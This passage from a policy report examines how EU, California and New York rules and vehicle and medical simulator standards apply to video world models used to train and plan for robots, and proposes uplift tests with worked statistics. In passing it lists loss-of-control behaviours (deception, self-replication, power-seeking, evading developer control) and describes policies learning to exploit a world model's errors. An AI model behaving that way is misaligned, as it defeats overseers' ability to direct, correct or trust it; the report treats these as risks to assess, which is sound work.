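A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for Model V would be 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yu and colleagues' extra video training for their robot controller took 10,752 processor-hours, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP on the assumptions used for Model V. A robot company could repeat that amount of training on Model V 150 times before reaching the limit.

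The answer can change if the robot company neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model. For an original model without systemic risk, the limit then becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same conversion would slightly exceed it. The robot company's duties could therefore depend on whether another company published its model's training compute.

The Commission's rules for adding up compute also distinguish between uses of a video model. They matter when someone uses Model V to help build a new general-purpose model and needs to know whether the new model's compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

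| How the new model uses Model V | What counts towards the new model's total |
|---|---|
| Starts from Model V's weights | All of Model V's training compute |
| Learns to imitate Model V (distillation) | None of Model V's training compute |
| Practises in Model V's rollouts | The compute that generated the rollouts, if they are private; probably not Model V's training |
| Consults Model V while planning | Nothing, because this happens after training |

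The third answer is uncertain because the Commission excludes the training of "auxiliary" models, such as reward models, but does not mention world models. It counts discarded data, so a developer that generated 3,000 rollouts and kept 553 would count all 3,000. The first row could matter for products such as Gemini Omni Flash. If its video component reuses the weights of a Gemini language model, the language model's compute counts too.

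This calculation would not apply to most robot controllers, because they output motor commands and do not meet the general-purpose indicator. A world-action model that also generates video from a written instruction might meet the indicator, even if nobody watches the video.

### What the Code of Practice asks about integration

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to always assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

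Loss of control is the closest of these to autonomy risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and autonomously creating or improving AI systems. If the company considered Model V by itself, it could address loss of control in one paragraph.

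But the Code's signatories also accept that an assessment should include the system's architecture, the computing resources available when the model runs, and "other software into which the model may be integrated", as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. METR's template lists tool use and interactions with other AI systems among the deployment conditions that developers consider, and the Code's list of relevant capabilities includes controlling physical systems. A company that sells Model V to robot makers can plainly foresee that they will put it in robots.

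The Code also requires lighter evaluations at "trigger points" during a model's life. A provider can define these points by training compute, user access or what the model can affect. Giving customers access to a motor-command interface would be a natural trigger. At least once a year, the provider must review whether its procedures suit the way it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months.

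This gives the EU a better basis than either state law provides for examining a video model as a component, but the basis is still weak. The sentence about other software is in a recital, which guides how people interpret the commitments but is not itself a commitment. The company would choose which integrations to study, and it could discuss robots in general terms without measuring how much Model V improves one. The Code's definition also concerns control of "a model", but here people might lose control of an agent that plans with Model V or was trained inside it.

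### What changed in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so Model V's developer could face a fine of up to about $60 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

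*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Language-model agents are already breaking into real websites, so a team this small will probably not start with video models.

The European Parliament also adopted amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy the EU time. The amendments delay the requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning finished systems with uses such as hiring or the safety functions of a machine. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated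 products. Until then, the Commission can question the maker of Model V about risks from robots, but the Act's main requirements for the AI inside those robots will not be in force. The Act will still not cover weapons after 2028, because it excludes AI systems used only for military purposes.

The compute threshold may not last. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, using measures of capability, or enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. Any of these changes could exempt Model V, since the argument for exempting it is that it is not among the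 most capable models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act's final amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law. Both laws apply to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Model V was trained with a fifth of that, so neither law covers it.

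Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California includes fine-tuning when it counts a model's training compute. This would rarely matter when a video model is converted to control robots. Yu and colleagues' extra training, for example, would add only about 0.2% to Model V's total compute.

A larger video model could qualify. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition does not mention text, and web video is a broad data set. A lawyer could argue that a model that outputs only video lacks generality, though the video can show almost anything. Adaptability would be the easiest condition to meet, because researchers have already turned Wan into robot controllers, a drone planner and a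 testing tool.

If the company trains a successor to Model V with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, California would require it to publish and follow a safety framework, because its revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York now also uses a revenue test for its heavier duties. Its original law instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

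The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, and both states define this narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the frontier model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
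- evaded the control of its developer or user

A video model that only predicts frames does none of these. If a robot trained in its worlds attacked a crowd, the robot's policy would have chosen the actions, and that policy might be a small network trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California also excludes harm to which the frontier model did not materially contribute, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The exclusion implies that a model's contribution as a component can count, but only if the model's conduct fits the list. A controller converted from the successor would fit more easily because the model itself would choose the actions.

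The law also fits shared failures poorly. If 10,000 delivery robots skidded on the same icy morning, they could injure far more than 50 people. But a court might treat the skids as thousands of separate accidents, and losing grip on ice is not a crime.

Robot makers that use someone else's model are mostly outside these laws. In New York, companies that only license other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So if a robot maker licensed Model V, neither it nor Model V's developer would have duties under the RAISE Act. California's lawmakers expected such gaps, and wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

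SB 53 is stronger than the EU rules on models that a company never releases. It requires large frontier developers to address catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, which could include using one as a private simulator to train agents. The EU's model rules apply to an internal model only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A simulator used to train a robot for sale might count as essential, but one used to train research agents probably would not.

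| Test | Answer for Model V | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Yes | A separate model with no text prompts |
| EU: systemic risk | Presumed | The Commission accepts that it is not among the most advanced models |
| EU: robot company that converts it becomes a provider | No | A conversion that uses 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| California: frontier model | No | More than five times the compute |
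| New York: frontier model, from January 2027 | No | More than five times the compute |

Unless it won its challenge, the company would have to assess Model V for loss of control in the EU, but it would have no obligations for the model in California or New York. The requirements differ because the compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, not because the jurisdictions disagree about whether video models can be dangerous.

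### How vehicle regulators judge a simulator

Car makers have long used simulations as evidence of safety, so vehicle regulators have had to decide when to accept them. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation for situations difficult to stage on a track or a real road. The manufacturer must show the tool's scope, its validity for the scenario in question, and how well its results match physical tests.

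The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems, known as the New Assessment/Test Method, develop this into a "credibility assessment" of the whole chain of virtual test tools. An assessor examines five properties:

- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real measurements
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
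- usability: what training its users need and how well the organisation manages its use
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the driving conditions and the assessment at hand

The earlier example of a world model that underestimated a car's stopping distance on a wet road shows why the last property matters. That model might match real braking on dry motorways, and an assessor could accept it for those. For wet roads, the assessor would want a comparison with real braking on a wet surface, which would reveal the error. The comparison also partly remedies the circular test, because the manufacturer has to produce measurements from outside the simulator.

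### Context of use in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) November 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, takes a similar approach. A manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer, such as whether a heart implant will crack after ten years of use. It then defines the model's context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering that question.

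The context of use determines the model's risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence the manufacturer needs that the model is accurate for that purpose.

Suppose the maker of a surgical robot has eight versions of a controller and a video world model as good as the fine-tuned Veo described earlier, which ranked policies well but underestimated their success rates. The maker could use the model to choose which two versions to try first on a laboratory bench. The model's influence on that decision would be moderate and the consequence of a mistake small, since bench tests would follow, so evidence that it ranks controllers accurately might be enough. If the maker wanted to use the model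 to skip the bench tests and claim that the robot injures fewer than one patient in 1,000, influence and consequence would both be very high, and the same evidence would be far from enough.

The FDA wrote this guidance for models based on physics and other scientific principles, and excluded models that learn from data. It therefore does not cover video world models, even though the concept suits them well. The agency has begun to apply the concept to AI elsewhere. Its January 2025 draft on AI models that support decisions about drugs also starts from the question of interest and the context of use.

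### What the simulator rules leave out

Both approaches apply only when a manufacturer offers simulated results to a regulator as evidence. If a company uses a world model only to train its product and proves safety by other means, it does not need to show that the model was credible. UN vehicle regulations also do not apply in the United States, so Waymo's simulator does not have to pass the UN assessment for its cars to operate there.

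Many of the machines in this report are neither road vehicles nor medical devices. A humanoid in a warehouse must meet general machinery and workplace rules, which cover matters such as emergency stops and how hard a moving arm may press against a person. Those rules have no comparable procedure for checking a generated world in which the robot learned its job. The gap is wider for household robots, which work around children and pets without a trained supervisor. Software agents that practise on generated screens have no such product regulator.

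Credibility rules are meant to catch simulators that are too inaccurate to trust, so even a complete set would address accidents rather than autonomy risk. An assessor of autonomy risk also has to worry about accurate simulators, because the more accurate a simulator is, the more it can help a developer train a capable agent. A world model that passes every credibility test could therefore also provide the greatest uplift.

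## Should assessment follow a model's interface or its downstream uses?

Vehicle regulators and the FDA judge a simulator separately for each use, but AI developers have mostly decided whether a video model needs autonomy tests by looking at its outputs. This is interface-based assessment, in which a model's inputs and outputs determine its tests. In use-based assessment, the tests depend on what other systems can do with the model's help.

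Both approaches allow testing of finished agents, but they differ on whether a component's developer should also test what the component adds to an agent.

### The case for the interface

A developer knows a model's interface before training starts, and an outsider can check it in minutes. If the rule were "run the autonomy tests on any model that outputs text, code or commands", almost everyone would apply it the same way. A rule based on downstream uses requires guesses about robots nobody has built yet, and two careful assessors could easily disagree.

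The interface is also a fair guide to what autonomy tests can measure. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that risk assessment will necessarily involve evaluating abilities such as agency, tool use and reasoning. A video generator would score close to zero on these. Testers' time is also scarce, and if a regulator's small team spent a week connecting a video generator to a robot arm, it would have a week less to test a more capable language model.

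The division of responsibility is an even better argument for assessing downstream uses. An agent's builder chooses and can change its goal, tools and permissions, while the maker of the video model may control none of them. If a better video model makes a robot dangerously capable, a good test of the finished robot should reveal the danger, whichever part caused it. A separate test of the video model would then add cost without catching anything new, and might encourage the robot's builder to assume that someone else had dealt with the problem.

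Changes in robotics could make the interface more informative. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, reports that the developers of LingBot-VA 2.0, a recent system, favour training on video and actions together from the start over adapting a general video generator. If that approach becomes standard, the models that matter most to robotics will output actions, and a rule based on interface will cover them. For now, several strong controllers start from video generators.

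### The case for downstream use

*Wan* (2025), the report that introduced the open Wan video generator, presents it as a way to expand creative video production and give academics good models to study. Within a year, Ye and colleagues had turned it into the robot controller DreamZero. An assessor looking at the two interfaces would have seen a film tool and a robot controller, although most of DreamZero's network came from Wan.

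Robotics researchers are interested in film tools other than Wan. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) includes SkyReels-V2, which it describes as a "film generative model", in its list of open models. More generally, Wang and colleagues write, "Architecture does not determine how a world model affects decisions." A model's interface can depend on a thin outer layer that a customer can replace, while the knowledge of how objects move stays in the weights.

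Tests at deployment can miss agents that unknown builders make from open weights or that companies train privately. Testing the shared component can also be efficient. If 50 robot makers adopt the same generator, its developer could measure the improvement once and warn them all, instead of leaving each to discover it after building a robot.

An exclusion can also outlast the facts that justified it, especially if it has no condition for ending, as with OpenAI's exclusion of Sora. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and tended to focus on predefined categories such as cyberattacks. These scores cover written commitments,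 so the companies may do better in practice. Still, a company that looks only for risks already on its list is unlikely to notice when a filmmaking tool is put to new uses.

### What Stanford's argument supports

In a July 2026 Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues argue that separate capability thresholds for renderers, simulators and planners are "easily gamed or outgrown". They conclude that safeguards should attach to a model's deployment context.

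A threshold based on a model's interface would be easy to game. If a rule required autonomy tests for planners but exempted simulators, a company could sell a simulator and publish a short program that uses it to search for good actions. Customers would then have a planner that the company never sold. A single system can also fit several categories. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Genie Envisioner, a video-based platform that combines policy learning, evaluation and simulation.

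Zhang and colleagues want evaluation to match function, so the output of a concept art renderer only has to look convincing, while a planner inside a robot needs repeated trials in varied real conditions. This is a good argument against exempting a model just because it outputs video, but it does not by itself support autonomy tests on the base model, meaning the general model before anyone adapts it to a job. Both examples test a model in a particular job. A base model may not have one on the day of its release, so an assessor cannot tell from this principle what to test.

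A defender of interface-based assessment could even cite the brief, because it places the most demanding tests close to the finished machine. The case for testing the base model also depends on tests at deployment missing something important or coming too late. This is plausible for open weights and for agents that a company trains privately, but much less plausible for a robot maker that licenses a model and must satisfy a safety regulator.

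Stanford HAI, which published the brief, discloses funding from Nvidia and Google and Li's role at World Labs. Deployment safeguards could shift some of the burden from companies like these to their customers. The institute says its funders do not determine its findings, and readers can check the argument about categories themselves.

### Objections to testing by use

People can use a video model in an unlimited number of ways, but an assessor can limit the testing by starting from a few severe outcomes and working back to the uses that might lead to them. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a similar approach to AI tools in biology. Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 for full assessment. Video models are easier to assess in one respect,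 because most of their uses in robotics fall into a few groups, such as planning and practice. The number of possible uses is therefore not a reason to avoid testing, though a good result covers only the uses that someone thought to include.

Developers can often foresee what others will build with their models, despite the objection that they can't, because they advertise those uses themselves. OpenAI and Google, for example, named robots or agents among the reasons their video models mattered.

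Wan is a harder case, since its developers presented it mainly as a creative and academic tool. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider it unlikely that a model's original developer could predict or mitigate the risks of every modification. A developer can still respond to what it observes. After DreamZero, for instance, the Wan team had good reason to test later versions on robots before release. But such testing would not affect weights that people had already downloaded, so the objection still largely holds for open models.

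Critics could also argue that assessing models by their downstream uses sets too broad a standard. Robots also need chips, cameras and physics engines, and nobody tests cameras for autonomy risk. The usual reply is to count only uplift, meaning what an input adds beyond the available alternatives. Replacing one good camera with another makes little difference to most robots, so cameras would not need assessment. Advanced chips would, but governments already control their export, which suggests that it is not absurd to scrutinise an input for what it enables.

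Physics engines are a difficult case for use-based assessment. In the real-robot comparison by Sharma and colleagues, a hand-built simulator gave an uplift of 16 percentage points over no practice, and the video model gave an uplift of 23 points over the simulator. The two differ in degree, and a consistent assessor would have to examine any hand-built simulator that helped as much as a video model. This objection doesn't defeat use-based assessment, but it shows that the approach needs a minimum level of uplift below which nobody has to test. No one has yet established what that minimum should be.

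Cost is the most practical objection, especially for people who build open models. Running Yu and colleagues' extra video training once for a new generator and once for a baseline would cost about $108,000. That is 0.4% of the cost of training the hypothetical Model V from the last section, but a university group that had trained a small world model for a few thousand dollars would spend far more on testing the model than on training it.

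A simpler check could spare most small developers a full assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes comparing a new model with models that developers have already evaluated. If a university's model predicted robot movements no better than Wan, its developers could reasonably end the assessment there, because anyone can already download Wan. The comparison would have to use robot tasks, since picture quality is a poor guide to usefulness.

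However, the burden of assessment includes acting on the results as well as testing. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a worrying result by giving only approved customers access to motor commands. A developer who planned to publish the weights has fewer choices and may have to delay or cancel the release. The objection that assessment is too burdensome is weak for large developers but still holds for open developers, because acting on a bad result could mean giving up the openness that makes their models useful.

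### The comparison with biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that help scientists design proteins, alter genomes or predict the effects of mutations. Like video generators, they have no goals of their own and would fail a standard autonomy test at the first step. Biosecurity researchers still consider some of these tools dangerous because of what people could do with them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 fully assessed tools "Red", or of high concern, and 15 "Amber", or in need of a follow-up assessment. Several of the red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system.

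The closest parallel is tools that an AI agent operates. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan, or embeds it in an agent that repeats and improves designs automatically. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* adds that the combination may have abilities that evaluators would miss if they examined the agent and the tool separately. It recommends testing them together, and cites a RAND study in which language-model agents could already choose and operate some biological tools. World Action Planner shows the same pattern in robotics. It combined Gemini with a video model and did far better than either could have alone.

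Biology provides a precedent for assessing a model that is not an agent. It is a weaker precedent for autonomy tests, because the main worry in biology is misuse by people. The Frontier Model Forum also discusses loss of control over agents that run biological work with little supervision, but most of its examples involve someone who wants to cause harm. The comparison is therefore a better reason to examine whether video models could be used in weapons than to examine them for autonomy risk.

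The path from the tool to a catastrophe is also shorter in biology. Experts in an exercise run by NTI, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic threats, found its fictional scenario of a pandemic that began with the misuse of AI and biology plausible. One successful design could start an outbreak that spreads by itself. A video model mostly contributes ordinary skills, such as grasping and steering, and every additional robot must be built.

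Physical obstacles also differ between biology and robotics. Belfer Center researchers note that misusing biology still requires laboratories, trained staff, equipment and suppliers of synthetic DNA, although these barriers are weakening. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but robot makers have no equivalent check, because the same robot arm may be able to pack fruit or assemble weapons. Hardware controls therefore offer less protection against dangerous uses of a video model, which slightly strengthens the case for assessing the model itself.

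Video models are easier to test directly than biological models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes it as an open question whether openly released biological models give an attacker more than published sequences and search tools already do. Testing this directly could be dangerous because it could mean making a deadlier virus. With a video model, researchers can safely count how many cups a robot lifts with and without it.

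Most developers of biological tools have not reduced the risk, even though it is recognised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards, and according to Zakaria, more than 60% of the tools in the highest risk group were open source. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, includes the option of identifying the riskiest tools and requiring assessments and safeguards only for those. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk. Both ideas would suit video models because they would require little work from most developers.

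### Options between the two positions

Some of the disagreement is about when to test and who should do it, so a developer or regulator need not choose a single position. The smallest change from current practice would be to test only finished agents, but thoroughly. This is enough when the builder is known, has the skill to test the agent and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. A large warehouse company that licenses a video model might meet all three conditions. Many countries could not rely on this approach yet, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that only about a third of the countries it assessed have relatively stable rules on agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability.

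Alternatively, a developer could start with light checks and add tests when the intended use changes. Nvidia already has a scheme of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and level of autonomy, then takes the highest of the three scores. The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical video generator, assuming that video generation counts as image synthesis.

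| Intended use of the same weights | Use score | Capability score | Autonomy score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Robotics | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defence | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No intended industry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At level 2, engineers only document their test results. At level 3, they also document how they reduced the risks, and review this periodically. Level 4 requires a detailed assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. If the intended use changes and the score rises, the new requirements apply before the next release. Nvidia also records its assumptions about intended use, which helps customers who build the model into something else.

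The scheme shows that a large developer considers use a workable basis for assessment. Its weakness is in the last row, where a model with no intended industry gets the same low score as a film tool, even though the uses of a model released openly for any purpose are the hardest to predict. Counting observed uses as well as intended ones would help, because Wan's score would then have risen once researchers began to publish robot controllers based on it. The scheme also would not lead directly to an autonomy test, since the hazards that Simkin and colleagues list for frontier models are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and discrimination.

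A framework can mention deployment without leading to tests of video models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each risk by deployment environment, source of threat and enabling capability, so it could cover models used as components, but all 18 models the laboratory tested were language models. A useful trigger for assessment must name both an event, such as the sale of a version that accepts motor commands, and the test that must follow.

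Developers and integrators (the companies that build a model into a product) could also share the work. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups. They also recommend that any rules for original developers cover the risks of later modifications, and that governments regulate the companies making those modifications only where the changes could raise risk to an unacceptable level. Because the proposal covers companies that modify a model, it might not cover a robot maker that trained a policy inside an unmodified world model. Rules for video models would therefore need a broader definition of who is covered.

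For autonomy risk, a sensible division of assessment would give each party the part it can see. The developer can compare its model with earlier ones and report how much it helps a standard agent. The integrator knows the agent's goal and permissions, and can test whether the agent stays within them. The operator decides how long the agent works without supervision. Zhang and colleagues propose that machines keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, inferred and did, so that investigators can assign responsibility after an accident, for example by asking whether the operator had enough information to override the machine.

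Dividing testing among the developer, integrator and operator can fail if each assumes that another has done it. The integrator would need to see the developer's results before relying on them, and the developer would need to state which uses it had not tested. With openly released weights, the integrator may be anonymous and the operator may keep no records, so the developer's test before release may be the only one that anyone can rely on.

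## What would an assessment by downstream use measure?

No AI developer appears to run a complete assessment of what other systems gain from its video models. But robotics researchers have published most of the necessary methods, and a developer could combine them into one procedure.

### When to test

Most video models will only ever make clips, so a developer needs a short list of events that call for particular tests.

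| Event | What the developer tests |
|---|---|
| It makes the model action-conditioned | Planning with the model, training policies in it and ranking policies with it |
| It decides to release the weights | Converting the model into a robot controller |
| It offers the model for robots or agent training, or uses it that way privately | That use |
| Other people build a robot or agent on an earlier version | The same use, before releasing the next version |

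Private use belongs on the list because outsiders may not know about it, and tests of open models have to come before release.

### Defining uplift

An assessor can measure uplift, the gain over the best available alternative, as a difference between two success rates at equal data and compute:

uplift = S(new model; D, C) − S(best alternative; D, C)

Here S is the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, D is the robot data and C is the computing budget. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar measure, policy lift, which compares a policy improved with a world model against a baseline policy. Lift is easier to measure because the assessor can choose the baseline, but a weak baseline inflates it. For example, the lift from Sharma and colleagues' video model would be 39 points over demonstrations alone, but only 23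 over practice in a hand-built simulator.

The same problem arises with controllers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained one controller from the weights of the Wan video generator and an otherwise identical one from random weights. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the first scored 97.7% and the second 84.4%, so video pretraining added about 13 points. But a robot builder would not start from random weights. On a harder version of the benchmark, the group's best controller based on Wan scored 64.5%, while one based on a small vision-language model scored 81.1%. These two controllers differ in design, so the gap does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that an assessor who did not compare against vision-language models could report an uplift that no robot builder would gain.

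An assessor also needs to define an equal budget. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a world-action model and a VLA trained on the same robot data for the same number of updates. In 240 simulated trials each, the world-action model succeeded 45.4% of the time and the VLA 43.8%. But the world-action model started from a 14-billion-parameter network and the VLA from a 4-billion-parameter one, so each of the world-action model's updates took more computation. An assessor should therefore fix the total computation rather than the number of updates. The budget should cover run time as well as training, because *World-in-World* (2025) reports that world models help agents substantially more when they get more computation at run time.

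### Four tests

The tests correspond to the main uses of video models in robotics that Mei and colleagues identify. The suggested numbers of trials are meant to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points.

| Test | Baseline | Outcome | Trials | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Best open video generator or VLA, with the same robot data | Success on real tasks absent from that data | 400 of each controller | The tester's training recipe |
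| Planning | Same planner with the best open world model | Success on unseen tasks | 230 matched pairs | Weak proposals or scoring |
| Practice | Equal practice in the best open world model or simulator | Success on a real robot | 400 of each policy | False successes in the generated world |
| Ranking | Best open world model or simulator | Real success rate of the policy it ranks first | 100 real trials of each of 10 policies | Too few policies |

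The tester uses a fixed budget, such as 50 hours of robot recordings, to convert each starting model into a controller. The conversion method can affect the result as much as the starting model does. Yu, Li and colleagues kept the Wan network, data and training budget the same but changed the training task from generating future video to predicting a compressed summary of future frames. The success rate on the harder benchmark rose from 55.3% to 64.5%. A fair test would therefore try several methods on every starting model and compare the best results.

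Uplift can also be negative. *WorldArena* paired each of six world models with an inverse dynamics model to control a simulated robot, with 100 attempts at each of two tasks. The best scores were 20% for adjusting a bottle and 35% for pressing a bell. The VLA π0.5 scored 77% and 66% on the same tasks.

To test how much a video model helps with planning, the tester keeps the planner's proposals and scoring the same and replaces only the predictor. A poor scoring method can hide the value of even a perfect predictor, so the tester should first run the planner in a simulator, using the simulator as the predictor. If perfect predictions barely help, the tester needs to fix the planner before using it to evaluate the video model.

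**Practice.** One copy of a policy trains in the new world model and another trains in the best alternative, and both then try the same tasks on a real robot. The tester should also record the policy's success inside the generated world, to check whether it learned to exploit the model's errors:

exploitability gap = success in the generated world − success in the real world

If a policy succeeds 90% of the time in the generated world and 50% of the time outside it, the gap between the two success rates is 40 percentage points. Yu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed roughly forty papers that used world models for decisions and found essentially none that reported this gap.

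Results can also vary between tasks. *WorldArena* reports training π0.5 on 25 generated examples per task. On the bell task, π0.5 succeeded 71% of the time with the best generated data and 66% with the simulator's own recordings. On the bottle task, the rates were 45% and 77%. Someone who tested only the bell task might have concluded that generated data was as good as the recordings.

To assess how well a world model ranks policies, the tester compares several policies' success on real robots with their success inside the model, using starting scenes that the model has not seen, as Ma and colleagues did. One useful score is the share of policy pairs that the model puts in the right order. The uplift, in percentage points, is the real success rate of the policy that the new model ranks first minus that of the policy that the best alternative ranks first.

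A correlation based on ten policies is imprecise. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success for 12 combinations of policy and task. Its own model had a correlation of 0.95, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano 0.67 and Ctrl-World 0.33. With 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.16 to 0.90. Ctrl-World agreed closely with the true results in *WorldArena*, where the comparison used five policies and a simulator. A model that ranks one set of policies well may therefore rank another badly.

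### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The company behind Model V, the hypothetical video generator from the discussion of laws, is considering releasing the model's weights. It uses 50 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 processor-hours to turn Model V into a controller, and uses the same amounts to adapt an open video generator and a VLA. The open generator does better than the VLA in pilot trials, so the company treats it as the best alternative to Model V. The company then runs new trials on 40 household tasks that were not in the recordings. The controller based on Model V succeeds 50% of the time and the alternative 35%, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

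The company uses the pilot to pick the best alternative because, if it picked from the main trials, it would tend to choose one that had been lucky and would therefore underestimate the uplift.

A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between two success rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trials. With 100 trials of each controller, this gives 0.15 ± 0.135. The table shows the interval for the same two success rates with different numbers of trials.

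| Trials of each controller | Successes with Model V | Successes with the alternative | 95% interval for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 7 | −15 to 45 points |
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 1 to 29 points |
| 400 | 200 | 140 | 8 to 22 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 11 to 19 points |

Suppose the company has decided that an uplift of 10 points requires further safeguards. After 20 trials of each controller, it cannot tell whether Model V helps. After 100, it can be fairly confident that Model V helps, but even after 400 it cannot tell whether the uplift is above 10 points.

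Many robotics experiments are much smaller than this. A controller that succeeds in five of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, according to a table of intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials they used to calculate a success rate. Even the 240 trials of each model in *EgoStudy* are too few to show that the world-action model is better. By the formula above, its lead of 1.6 points has an interval from about −7 to 11 points.

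*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that it takes about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Testers can use fewer trials if they start both controllers from identical positions and compare the results pair by pair. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can reveal a 20-point gap. Without pairing, telling 50% from 70% takes about 93 trials of each controller. The 230 pairs suggested for the planning test are based on the assumption that the two predictors lead to different results in 30% of pairs.

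Running more trials whenever the result looks inconclusive makes false positives more likely. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that lets researchers check results as they go and stop early without increasing that risk. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail.

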